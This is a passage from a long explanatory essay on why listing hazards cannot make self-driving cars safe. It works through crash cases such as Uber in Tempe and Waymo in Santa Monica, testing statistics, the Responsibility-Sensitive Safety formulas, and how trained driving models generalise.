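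Templeton puts most of the technical blame on the lost history. Driving software often reclassifies objects, but this does little harm if it stores where each object has been. In this case, he says, the software should have concluded that "whatever this is, it's moving across the street".

Uber knew about this hazard before the crash. Its test vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they occasionally met people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber's training prepared operators for such pedestrians, but the company did not write the hazard into the software. The crash is good evidence that a company can fail to write in even a hazard it knows well, though it does little to show that hazards are endless.

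After the crash, Uber added a new entry so that a pedestrian anywhere could have the goal of crossing the road. It also changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, which helps with every moving object, including those that no engineer has listed. It removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking to make a crash less severe, and left Volvo's emergency braking on. When Uber replayed the sensor data through its September 2018 software, the new version labelled Herzberg a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. Uber ran this simulation itself, and the new version contained other changes, so the result can't show how much the new entry contributed.

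### How combinations multiply

Herzberg was walking a bicycle. Uber's software had one class for pedestrians and another for cyclists. Templeton thought the software probably had no class for a person walking a bicycle, who looks somewhat like a cyclist but moves mostly like a pedestrian. Engineers can add that class, but they would then need to consider a person walking a bicycle with a child on the saddle, or one who drops the bicycle and runs.

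Even a modest inventory produces a long list of cases. Suppose engineers recognise 20 types of actor, such as adults, children, dogs, cyclists and buses, and 15 actions, such as walking, falling, turning and reversing. That gives 20 × 15 = 300 combinations of actor and action. Most interesting situations involve at least two actors, and the setting also matters, since a wet junction at night calls for different driving from a sunny school street. With two actors and 60 settings, there are 300 × 300 × 60 = 5.4 million cases. If an engineer could deal with each one in ten minutes, all of them would take 900,000 hours, or about 450 years of full-time work. Adding a third actor multiplies the number of cases by another 300, to about 1.6 billion.

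The same multiplication applies to any system whose circumstances vary in several ways at once. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) give the general formula in *Blind-Spot Mass*, where the number of possible states is the product of the number of values each factor can take. They also note that physical constraints reduce the effective number. Some combinations are impossible, such as a bus climbing a tree, and others pose little danger, such as a cyclist passing a parked bus on a dry afternoon. The figure of 5.4 million also counts each pair of actors in both orders, so a dog with a cat and a cat with a dog are separate cases. Counting each pair once leaves 2.7 million, which is still far too many to list in advance.

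An online essay, *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, applies similar arithmetic to the faults inside a car. It calculates that if a car has 100 subsystems and any six can interact to cause a new problem, there are 100⁶, or a trillion, places where problems can occur. This overcounts, because it treats the same six subsystems in a different order as a different problem and lets a subsystem interact with itself. There are about 1.2 billion distinct groups of six. More importantly, a commenter objected that a large number of possible failures does not make those failures likely. He wrote that real failures at the time looked more like classifying a woman holding a bicycle as a woman riding one. His objection is fair against anyone who treats 5.4 million as a count of likely accidents. The count shows only that nobody can go through all the cases, so whoever writes the list must guess which ones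 matter.

In practice, engineers write one entry for dogs and another for cats, rather than one for every pair, and the planner keeps the car clear of both. This works when the right response to a pair combines the responses to each member, as with a dog and an unrelated parked car, but it fails when the relation between the two changes what the car should do.

In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, compares two scenes that both contain a person, a pole and a stop sign. In one scene, the pole stands in the ground and a pedestrian is resting a hand on it. The car should stop, let the pedestrian cross if they want to, and then drive on. In the other, a construction worker is holding the pole, and the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round to "slow". Any good set of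 training data contains people, poles and stop signs, so only the combination is new.

An engineer writing a rule for this would begin with something like "stop, wait until the way is clear, then go". The construction worker requires an exception for a sign that someone is holding. But the pedestrian's hand is also on the pole, so the exception must apply only when the pole isn't fixed in the ground. A camera may not see the base of the pole, so the engineer might use other clues, such as high-visibility clothing, a visible construction zone, or a map of permanent signs. Koopman points out that the construction zone might be round a corner and the map might be wrong or missing. An early perception system that his team tested might also have missed the worker, because it had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. The apparent reason was that its training had included neither rain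 nor construction zones.

School streets need further conditions. A crossing guard's stop sign counts only when the guard holds it out, and the folding sign on a school bus counts only when it is extended. A large stop sign printed on a pupil's T-shirt does not count at all. Each condition is easy to write once someone has thought of it, but this is McCarthy's qualification problem again, with ordinary things at a junction in place of the oars and the leaky boat.

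### A billion miles of testing

One answer is to add hazards to the list as the cars encounter them. A company drives its cars until something goes wrong, fixes the problem, and resumes driving. The common hazards will turn up soon, and perhaps those that never turn up are too rare to matter.

Koopman explained why this may not work in a talk to a NASA workshop, *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018). He began with how much testing a company might need. If the target is one critical accident per 100 million miles, the company must drive several times that distance to have any confidence in the result. Koopman settled on a billion miles, which he estimated is about 25 round trips on every road in the world.

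Koopman then supposed that a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, or 1,000 times over the whole test. The value of the test depends on how many different kinds of surprise there are. He compared 100 kinds with 100,000, assuming in each case that all kinds are equally common.

| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Surprises before any fixes | One per million miles | One per million miles |
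| Miles between surprises of the same kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Average appearances of each kind in the test | 10 | 0.01 |
| Share of kinds that appear | Nearly all | About 1% |
| Surprises after engineers fix every kind that appeared | Close to none, with luck | One per 1.01 million miles |

If there are 100 kinds of hazard, engineers see each one about ten times during the test. With 100,000 kinds, almost every surprise is the first of its kind, and fixing it removes 1/100,000 of the danger, so fixing about 1,000 problems makes the car about 1% safer.

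More driving would help only slowly. On Koopman's assumptions, it would take about 69 billion miles for half of the 100,000 kinds of surprise to appear and for the rate of surprises to halve. Simulation is much cheaper than driving, but Koopman noted that it tests only what somebody has thought of. Brooks's correspondent Brad described a simulator that generates a thousand variants of every strange event, which would thoroughly test situations similar to known surprises but miss other kinds.

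The example's weakest assumption is that all kinds of surprise are equally common. Real hazards surely are not. Suppose that half of the surprises come from 50 fairly common kinds and the other half from 50,000 very rare ones. A billion miles of testing would let engineers fix nearly all of the common kinds, and the rate would improve from one surprise per million miles to about one per two million. After that, progress would almost stop. Fast improvement can therefore occur even with a long tail, which Koopman also calls a heavy tail, and a company that extrapolated from its early progress would be too optimistic.

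*What's Hard About Long Tails?* adds that fixing the common problems also removes the warning signs. In its example, a fire insurer learns to prevent the fires that happen every year or every decade. It then has many quiet years, even though it has done nothing about the rarest and largest fires. The essay's model puts no limit on the size of a loss. Commenters rightly objected that real losses are bounded, and the author agreed, saying that the practical trouble comes from large numbers of unrelated rare events, each with limited consequences. That version fits cars better, because the number of people one crash can kill is limited.

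Nobody has established how heavy the tail of road hazards is. Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide about the real world. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, complained that nobody had rigorously defined the long-tail problem or analysed its properties, though people in the field talked about it constantly. Koopman's example is therefore an argument about what could happen. It shows that a billion miles and a thousand successful fixes would not establish that a car is safe.

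Some engineering standards still rely on a growing list. Under ISO 21448, a standard for the safety of automated driving functions, companies look for events that expose weaknesses, fix those weaknesses, and add the events to a catalogue of scenarios, which can then support a decision to release the car. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that with a heavy tail of rare hazards, finding enough of the unknown ones might cost more than any company could afford, even if all the evidence about known hazards looked good. Koopman is slightly more hopeful in the abstract for *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, and expects engineers to gain something by generalising from what they have observed to whole classes of unusual situations. But Koopman still doubts that a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing can make a car safe enough.

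By 2026, Koopman thought the companies had spent tens of billions of dollars learning this. He also rejects the original argument's standard for edge cases, saying the question "was never about catching them all". He asks whether companies can catch enough of them that people will accept the risk from the rest, and he expects that to take at least another decade, if it can happen at all.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

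A company can't tell which of Koopman's two worlds it is in from the rate of surprises alone, because both begin with one per million miles. If the same few kinds of surprise keep coming back, its list of hazards is probably nearly complete, but not if almost every surprise is new.

The Good-Turing estimate turns this into a number. It bears the names of Alan Turing and of I. J. Good, who published it in 1953, and ecologists use the same idea to estimate how many animals belong to species they have not yet found. Pal and colleagues give the formula as

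chance that the next event is of an unseen kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ events seen.

Suppose a fleet has logged 1,000 hazardous events. Engineers sort them into 240 kinds, 60 of which have happened only once. The estimated chance that the next hazardous event will be of a new kind is 60 ÷ 1,000, or 6%. If the fleet meets a hazardous event every 10,000 miles, it should expect one of a new kind about every 167,000 miles. The estimate doesn't depend on how the other 940 events are divided among the remaining 180 kinds.

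The kinds of event seen only once can be used to estimate how likely the next event is to be of a kind never seen. Exactly 60 of the 1,000 events in the log are the only ones of their kind, so each of them would have been new to someone who knew only the other 999. That is 6% of the log, and the next event should have about the same chance of being new to someone who has seen the whole log.

The estimate differs sharply between Koopman's two worlds long before a car has driven a billion miles. After 100 million miles, a car in either world has met about 100 surprises. In the world with 100 kinds of surprise, about 37 kinds should have appeared exactly once, so the estimate is about 37%. In the world with 100,000 kinds, nearly all 100 surprises should be of kinds seen only once, so the estimate is close to 100%. After a billion miles, the estimate is almost zero in the first world and 99%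 in the second.

The method's weakness is that somebody has to decide what counts as a kind, and that choice can determine the estimate regardless of the car. If engineers put every event in the single kind "something in the road", no kind has occurred just once and the estimate is zero. If they treat every event as unique, with its own light, weather and positions, the estimate is 100%.

Pal and colleagues demonstrated this with data from motion sensors that people wore during activities such as walking and cycling. Recordings of two people fell into 14 states when sorted by activity alone, 44 when the researchers also accounted for the sensor's tilt, and 78 when they added the intensity of the movement. Because the number of recordings stayed the same, each state had fewer examples, and more of the activity fell in states with too few. With a still finer division, about 95% of it fell in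 states with fewer than five examples. The same would happen with driving data. "Child crossing" might have thousands of examples and "child pulling a wagon across a wet street at dusk" none, though they could describe the same event.

The estimate also doesn't measure danger. An unseen kind of hazard might be a new sort of litter or something deadly. Pal and colleagues propose multiplying each state's probability by the seriousness of a failure there, but someone would have to guess that seriousness for kinds not yet seen.

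A company that keeps checking the estimate and stops testing as soon as it looks good will tend to stop at a lucky moment, because estimates go up and down by chance. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, developed a method that recalculates an upper limit on the chance of an unseen failure after every test. With high probability, the true chance stays below that limit at every check, so a company can stop whenever it likes. They tried the method on records of software agents that write code, not on cars. In its basic form, it also assumes that the tests resemble later use. A fleet tested in Phoenix would get a limit that holds for Phoenix, but it could meet many new kinds of hazard in its first week in Boston. An extension of the method covers tests that differ from later use in a known way, but a company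 entering a new city may not know what the differences are.

### Fewer responses than hazards

Li and colleagues also suggest a way to define a kind, and it is useful well beyond statistics. A failure counts as unseen only if the fixes engineers have already made would not prevent it. Under that definition, a wagon is not a new kind of hazard for a car that already slows down for a shopping trolley in the same position, however different the two look.

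The best reply to the arithmetic of combinations is that a car can do only a few things: slow down, stop, wait, steer around something, pull over, sound the horn or carry on. Most rare cases must therefore share a response with common ones. A car should stop for a fallen senior, a dropped mattress or a child sitting in the road, and it can brake without knowing which one is ahead. If 5.4 million cases call for a few dozen distinct responses, including variations in how hard to brake and how much room to leave, engineers might be able to list every response even though they could never list every hazard.

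The same point changes Koopman's example, in which 100,000 kinds of surprise are ruinous because each fix removes only one. If a single software change dealt with 1,000 kinds, 100 such changes could cover them all, and the first few surprises from each group might be enough to show engineers what to change. The Tempe crash is a small example. The new goal for pedestrians helps only with people the software recognises as pedestrians, while keeping an object's history helps with anything that moves, including people on foot, dogs and wagons. In the comments on *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, the author says that people have backup rules, such as "don't hit things", that do not depend on classifying the thing correctly.

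Choosing among responses can still be hard, even when there are few of them. In both of Koopman's stop-sign scenes, the car should first stop, which a general response handles without a special entry. But to decide when to go again, the car must know whether the pole is fixed or held by a worker. Similarly, the car can brake for a dog already in the road without knowing that dogs chase cats, but it needs that knowledge to slow down before the dog appears. A shared response covers many unlisted hazards once they are visible obstacles, but far fewer of those that a driver has to anticipate.

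A general response can also trigger when nothing is wrong. Uber suppressed hard braking because it worried about false alarms. A car that brakes violently for a drifting plastic bag can injure its passengers or cause a crash behind it. Engineers who don't name the hazard still have to specify what should trigger the response.

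## General safety rules that do not name the hazard

The most obvious reason for a car to brake is that something solid is in its way, whatever the object is. The argument for listing every hazard leaves out general rules like this one. A few such rules can cover an enormous number of unlisted hazards, but the car must first detect the object and predict where it will go.

### Detecting that a space is occupied

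A lidar sensor times the reflections of its laser pulses. Each reflection means that something is at a certain point and that the space between the sensor and that point is clear. Software can divide the surroundings into small cells, perhaps 20 centimetres across, and mark each one as occupied, free or unknown. Unknown cells are those no pulse has reached, such as those behind a van. The planner then keeps the car out of the occupied cells.

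An occupancy grid divides the space around a car into cells and marks which are occupied, without needing object classes. A child's wagon, a mattress and a person lying in the road would each fill a few cells. Trained networks can also estimate occupied space from camera images, though they may do this less well for shapes unlike those in their training data.

The grid also makes errors. Spray and exhaust steam reflect laser pulses, so the car can brake for them. If engineers have the software ignore any cell with fewer than five reflections, the car will no longer brake for steam, but it may also ignore a chain across a driveway if the chain returns only two or three.

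In a letter to Waymo about an investigation of its cars, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, listed collisions with gates, chains and parked vehicles. A chain is thin, but a parked vehicle is large and surely has a class in the software. Collisions like these can happen because the sensors miss an object or the planner misjudges the gap, so a perfect grid would prevent only some of them.

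### Predicting from motion alone

The car also needs to know where an object in the road will be in two seconds. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a driver-assistance technology company, gives a very simple method called naive prediction. It uses only the object's position, speed and acceleration, and assumes that the acceleration stays the same, except that an object that is slowing down stays still once it stops. If a wagon is rolling at 1 metre per second and losing half a metre per second every second, it should stop after two seconds, 1 metre farther on. The software can calculate this from the wagon's recent positions, without identifying it as a wagon. In Tempe, Uber's software kept discarding an object's recent positions.

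Naive prediction works badly for a child wobbling on a bicycle, because the child keeps changing direction. A more cautious method is to work out everywhere a road user could reach. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes work of this kind by Althoff and colleagues, who leave out behaviour that would make the other road user solely responsible for a crash.

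Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian standing in a residential street. They allow the pedestrian to accelerate for half a second at 2 metres per second squared, then brake at the same rate. The pedestrian can then move 25 centimetres while speeding up and another 25 while stopping, so the car must be able to stay more than 50 centimetres from where the pedestrian was standing. For someone already running at 10 kilometres an hour, they put the distance at roughly 15 metres, but their parameters seem to give only about 5, so the 15 may be a mistake.

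These distances depend on how fast the engineers think an object can move, and a dog can accelerate much faster than an elderly person. If the software has no label for an object, the engineers still have to choose a limit for how fast it can move. The car will brake for everything near the kerb if the limit is high, but if it is low, a fast dog will leave the predicted area before the car has responded.

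### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues built their predictions into a larger set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. They did not try to prevent every accident. A car in the middle lane of a busy highway, with traffic on all sides, can do nothing to guarantee that nobody will hit it. Their aim was that an autonomous vehicle should never cause an accident and should make up for other people's reasonable mistakes. They started from five rules:

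1. Do not hit the vehicle in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on the right of way.
4. Be careful where the view is limited.
5. Avoid any accident that you can avoid without causing another.

The first rule requires a minimum distance between a car and the vehicle ahead of it:

d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a_accel ρ² + (v_r + a_accel ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. The example values below are only for illustration.

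| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| d_min | Minimum safe gap between the two vehicles | 40 m |
| v_r | Speed of the rear car | 20 m/s (45 mph) |
| v_f | Speed of the front vehicle | 20 m/s |
| ρ | Response time of the rear car | 0.5 s |
| a_accel | Greatest acceleration of the rear car during its response time | 2 m/s² |
| b_min | Braking that the rear car will at least achieve after that | 4 m/s² |
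| b_max | Hardest braking that the rear car expects from the front vehicle | 8 m/s² |

The formula describes a bad case in which the front vehicle suddenly brakes as hard as it can, while the rear car speeds up for half a second before it responds. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers in that half second, 10.25 metres in the example. The third is the 55 metres it then needs to stop. The last subtracts the 25 metres the front vehicle travels before it stops, which leaves about 40 metres.

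The formula does not depend on what kind of object is ahead. If the object is a wagon lying in the lane, its speed v_f is zero, so the last term disappears and the minimum distance becomes 65 metres.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule will never hit the vehicle in front, provided that vehicle brakes no harder than b_max and does not reverse. A collision can happen only after the gap has fallen below the minimum. Once the gap is that small, the rear car has ρ seconds to respond and must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The minimum is large enough for the car to stop in time even in the worst case. The same reasoning applies each time the gap becomes too small, so the proof covers the whole drive. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed the result for distances along a lane with KeYmaera X, a program that checks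 mathematical proofs about moving systems.

A proof like this covers every combination of speeds, including those that nobody has tested. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues dismissed safety cases that rely on lists of scenarios, because they thought a car's success in one scenario was weak evidence of how it would handle similar ones.

RSS also avoids most of the calculations needed to consider road users in combination. The car works out how hard it must brake for each road user separately, then applies the hardest braking required. With ten road users in view, it does ten calculations. However, this method ignores relations between road users, such as a dog chasing a cat.

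Some evidence suggests that autonomous vehicles are good at what the first rule requires. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less than human drivers did. That figure does not isolate the effect of any particular rule, since a computer is never distracted by a phone and would do better than human drivers anyway.

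The proof depends on its parameters. If b_max is too low, the vehicle ahead may brake harder than the formula assumes. If it is extremely high, the rear car must treat everything in front as stationary and stay 65 metres back at 45 mph, which ordinary traffic does not allow. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to choose the values, and accepted that these could differ on wet or icy roads. The sensors must also detect objects and report their positions and speeds correctly, because the formula can't account for anything they miss.

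RSS deliberately does not require cars to be always prepared for one familiar highway case, in which the vehicle ahead swerves around a broken-down truck. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that this would require a follower at 30 metres per second to stay about 45 metres back, even with very hard braking. Highway drivers often keep much less distance than that, so RSS allows a car to assume that the driver in front is keeping a safe distance from whatever is ahead. If that assumption is wrong, the follower must brake or steer away if it can. If it can't, it may crash without being responsible under the rules.

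RSS needs extra rules for pedestrians, and these do depend on some labels. Engineers must set different acceleration limits for people and vehicles, and decide who has priority on each kind of road. On a typical residential street, pedestrians have priority and cars must be cautious. On some other roads, a car may drive as if people on the pavement will stay there. The list is still very short compared with millions of scenarios, but the car has to identify roughly what is around it and what sort of street it is on.

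Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also prove that if all road users obeyed RSS, there would be no collisions. The proof gives little assurance about the four hazards, because dogs and small children will not follow the rules.

### The child behind the stopped cars

A careful driver slows down where a child might be hidden from view. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tried to turn this into a rule. They began with the strictest version, in which the car assumes that any hidden place may contain something moving at any speed. Such a car could never pull out past a building, because a fast enough vehicle might always be approaching behind it. So they exempted "unreasonable" situations, such as a hidden road user moving faster than a set limit. That limit can depend on the car's position on the map, who has priority and other features of the scene.

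In one of their examples, a child is behind a parked car, and they conclude that the autonomous vehicle may assume the child will not dart out. This exception is hard to accept as it stands, because many drivers passing parked cars worry that a child will do just that.

Without the exception, the car would have to drive slowly enough to stop before reaching the place where a child might appear. Its stopping distance is

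d = v t + v² / (2a),

where v is its speed, t its reaction time and a its rate of braking. Suppose the car reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road. At 17 mph (7.6 metres per second), it travels 1.5 metres before braking and 4.1 metres while braking, or about 5.6 metres in all. At 10 mph, it needs only about 2.3 metres.

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 in the morning, a Waymo car with nobody inside struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the right rear door of the fifth, went round its front, and crossed quickly behind a Chevrolet Suburban that had stopped ahead. The Waymo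 car was travelling at 17 mph and braked, but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that the car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge, and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo added that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, a figure that Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) attributes to the company's computer modelling. The safety board has not published an impact speed.

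Waymo's claim about a human driver is plausible if the human was also going at 17 mph, as Waymo seems to assume. With the reaction time and braking assumed above, a car that slows from 17 mph to 6 mph travels about 5.1 metres after the child appears. A human who braked equally hard over that distance and hit her at 14 mph would have reacted in about half a second, which is quick for a person. But a driver with the same reaction time and braking who had been going at 10 mph would have stopped in about 3.7 metres, without hitting her.

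Even a small reduction in speed might have prevented the collision. From 15 mph, the Waymo car's stopping distance would have been about 4.6 metres, half a metre less than the distance available. With a different reaction time or braking rate, the car would still have stopped in time, provided that both were the same at either speed. Braking distance depends on the square of speed, so slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph takes more distance than stopping from 15 mph (17² − 6² = 253, while 15² = 225). The calculation assumes constant braking and that the girl would have appeared at the same distance from the car, and it relies on Waymo's approximate figures.

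According to the safety board, the crash happened in a school zone with a 25-mph limit, about 40 feet (12 metres) beyond the end of a 15-mph school zone. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was probably breaking the 15-mph limit moments earlier. It may have been, but gentle acceleration after leaving the 15-mph zone would also explain why the car was travelling at 17 mph when the girl appeared.

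Whether the car should have been going more slowly matters more than whether it broke a limit. It was drop-off time at a school and children were getting out of a line of stopped cars, so there was good reason to think a child might run out. NHTSA (2026) also noted a crossing guard, other children and several double-parked vehicles nearby, and opened an investigation into whether the car had shown "appropriate caution". It asked Waymo how its cars identify school zones, set their speed there and detect groups of children, but the answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply.

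The car should probably have been driving slower than 17 mph, even though that was already well below the 25-mph limit. Hindsight does make this child seem easier to anticipate than she was, and a car that crawled past every parked vehicle in a city would hold up traffic all day. But the car would have needed to crawl only near the school, at certain hours, and driving 100 metres at 10 mph instead of 17 takes only about nine seconds longer.

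To do this, the car would need an explicit representation, such as a map of schools with their drop-off times. Each entry would describe a place rather than a hazard, so it would cover children with wagons and bicycles as well as children on foot. RSS could use such a map because its limits on hidden road users can vary with location. A company could assume that a hidden pedestrian may run near a school at 8:30 but not beside a freeway. More bluntly, it could stop offering rides at those times. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that school districts in Austin and Atlanta asked Waymo to do this during pickup and drop-off hours, after repeated trouble with school buses.

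Other companies' cars may have similar difficulties near schools. In October, NHTSA (2026) took up a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed posted speed limits in active school zones. The petitioner supplied three links to videos, and NHTSA has not yet decided whether the allegation merits a full investigation.

By March 2026, the safety board had not determined the probable cause of the Santa Monica crash. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), a Reuters report of 9 November in The Straits Times, mentions NHTSA's investigation of the crash but gives no findings.

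### When the car has to know what the thing is

A car can use a general rule to handle some very strange scenes once the hazard is in plain view. In a 2015 talk, Chris Urmson of Google's self-driving car project described a car that came across a woman in an electric wheelchair chasing a duck in the road. No driving manual covers this, and it is very unlikely that any engineer had written an entry for it. The car slowed down and handled the situation safely.

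The woman in the wheelchair was chasing the duck, as in the dog and cat example, but the car did not need to recognise the chase. Both she and the duck were visible and slow, so the car could keep clear of each. If the car had seen only the duck, the same rule would have given it no reason to expect a wheelchair. Urmson was promoting the cars and chose the example, so it shows that a general response can work, but not how often it does.

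In other situations, a car that detects only that a space is occupied will behave badly. An empty plastic bag can fill the same cells as a rock. A car that refuses to approach any occupied cell will wait for a flock of birds that would have flown off as it approached. A snowman beside a pedestrian crossing is about as big and still as someone waiting to cross, so a car that gives way to anything of that size could wait there indefinitely. These mistakes are mostly a nuisance, at least on a quiet street.

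Deciding whether to brake for small animals is harder, because braking can injure people. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second with a truck 15 metres behind it at the same speed. The truck driver takes a second to react, and the truck then brakes at 5 metres per second squared. If the car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it stops in 25 metres. The truck needs 60 metres to stop and has only 40, so it will hit the car. If the car brakes at 3, the truck will not reach it, but the car needs about 67 metres to stop.

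For a child 30 metres ahead, the car should brake hard and accept the risk of being hit by the truck behind it. For a squirrel, it should probably brake gently. A dog and a crouching toddler can be about the same size, so the grid alone may not tell them apart, and that distinction matters most. Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the truck driver would be responsible for the crash because the truck was following too closely, but this does not protect the car's passengers.

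In most of these cases, the car can manage without an exact name as long as it can detect whether the thing is a person, whether it is solid and whether it is likely to get out of the way. A system might recognise these broad properties in something nobody had listed. But a grid of occupied cells does not contain them, so the system has to get them from another source.

### Something under the car

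In late 2025, a Waymo car in San Francisco killed a neighbourhood cat, KitKat. Video showed him under the vehicle for several seconds before the car pulled away and crushed him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026). A woman was crouching beside the car, trying to coax him out. Critics said a human driver would easily have noticed that something was wrong. Weeks later, another Waymo car in the city hit an unleashed dog, but the newspaper gives too little detail to judge whether any driver could have avoided it.

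A rule against driving into occupied space should in principle protect a cat under the car, but a roof-mounted sensor cannot see beneath the vehicle. Under the strictest blocked-view rule, the car would always treat that space as possibly occupied and could never set off. It therefore needs some other evidence that something may be there, and in this case the evidence was the woman. A person who crouches beside a stationary car and reaches towards its wheels usually has a reason, so a driver would not need to see the cat to get out and check. A system that only keeps clear of people would register her as a person beside the car and treat the way ahead as clear.

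In October 2023, a similar failure injured a woman in San Francisco. A human driver struck her, and she ended up beneath a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi service, which has since closed. The car then pulled over, dragging her 20 feet (about 6 metres), according to Streetsblog USA.

Pulling over after a collision is normally good practice, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause a second crash. The rule also covers many unlisted events, since it applies whatever the car has hit. Here it was the wrong response, because the rule should have applied only if nobody was under the car. McCarthy's qualification problem therefore affects general rules as well as lists. Engineers can write far fewer rules than there are hazards, but each rule has exceptions, and they may learn of one only when someone is injured.

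After its collision in Santa Monica, Waymo's car stopped in its lane and stayed there until a remote assistance agent, a person who advises the vehicle from a distance, gave it directions to the kerb. Staying put is the safer default when a car has just hit a person, though it would be a poor one after a scrape on a freeway.

Engineers could also deal with hazards under a car without naming cats or pedestrians. They could mount a sensor there, or they could have the software remember where things were when they disappeared from view. If something vanished beside the front wheel and never came out, the car would then stay where it was. Either measure would cover anything the sensors had detected.

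## What trained driving models carry over to unfamiliar cases

A trained driving model may respond to properties that an occupancy grid leaves out, such as whether something is a person. No one has to name these properties, because the model can learn to respond to them from the drivers in its training recordings. In recent tests, models slowed down for many things they had never encountered, but often failed when they had to steer around something or wait.

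### Learning from recorded drives

Most end-to-end models learn by imitating human drivers. Engineers record people driving and cut the recordings into examples, each pairing sensor data with the path the driver took next. Training then adjusts the network to bring its path closer to the driver's. The model in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024), for example, uses lidar and images from seven cameras to produce a path for the next six seconds.

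A driving model may handle a wagon even if nobody ever mentions wagons, partly because similar inputs usually lead to similar outputs. Suppose drivers slowed to 20 kilometres an hour when a pedestrian stood 1 metre from their lane, and to 30 when the distance was 3 metres. A model that learned from both will probably choose about 25 at 2 metres, even if no recording shows that distance.

Training pushes a driving network to treat scenes alike when people drive through them in much the same way, even if the images differ. A street at noon and the same street at dusk differ in nearly every pixel, but people drive through them similarly, so the network learns to treat them alike. For the same reason, it might treat a child pulling a wagon much like a child pushing a pram.

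A driving model can also combine skills it learned separately. For example, a model that has learned to drive fast on highways and to edge around obstacles in town may be able to edge around an obstacle on a highway.

Imitation is limited because the model learns only from the paths drivers took, not from their reasons. If a detail never changed what drivers did in the recordings, nothing in the training teaches the model to respond to it. The model can also learn the wrong cue. *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives the example of a model that decides whether to stop or go based on what surrounding drivers do, rather than on what made them stop. Such a model could do well in heavy traffic but fail when alone at a junction.

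### Between the clusters and far outside them

Koopman pictures training data as clusters of points, one for dry days and another for wet days. A road damp after rain lies between them. A frozen or flooded road lies far outside both. Engineers call such cases out-of-distribution, meaning statistically unlike the training data.

Koopman warns that a model trained on dry and wet roads might arbitrarily treat a damp road as fully dry or fully wet, rather than choosing behaviour in between. But blending learned behaviours can also be dangerous. If half the recorded drivers passed a fallen branch on the left and half on the right, the average of their paths runs straight into the branch. Many newer models avoid this by producing several candidate paths and choosing one.

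The model may have nothing to extrapolate from on the frozen road, but it will still produce a path, because a network produces an output for any input.

A child with a wagon probably falls between clusters of training examples, near children, prams and shopping trolleys. A senior lying in the road may be far outside the clusters if nearly everyone in the recordings was upright. A dog chasing a cat combines ordinary parts in a rare way, like the construction worker holding a stop sign in Koopman's example. Real driving data has far more than two dimensions, and nobody can tell by looking at a scene where a network will place it, so researchers have to withhold some situations from training and test the model on them.

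### Leaving out whole types of scenario

Zheng and colleagues, some of whom work for the carmaker Li Auto, ran such an experiment on real driving data. They collected about 4 million examples from more than 30,000 hours of driving and sorted them into 23 types of scenario. They withheld two types, steering around an obstacle on a highway and waiting to turn, and trained models on the other 21. They also removed test examples that overlapped with any other type.

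The model trained on 50,000 examples did clearly worse on the withheld types than on similar types it had trained on. With 2 million examples, the gap was much smaller. On the highway obstacles, the model came closer to the human driver's path than it did on some familiar types. Zheng and colleagues think the model combined highway driving with the slow manoeuvres around obstacles that it had learned elsewhere.

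This is direct evidence against the claim that every type of situation must appear in the training data, but the test was fairly gentle. Both withheld types are routine manoeuvres whose parts appeared in the other 21 types. The test was also open-loop, meaning software compared the model's path with the human driver's and the model never controlled a car. The average difference between the paths can be small even if a few of the model's paths are dangerous.

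### Seventeen new situations in a simulator

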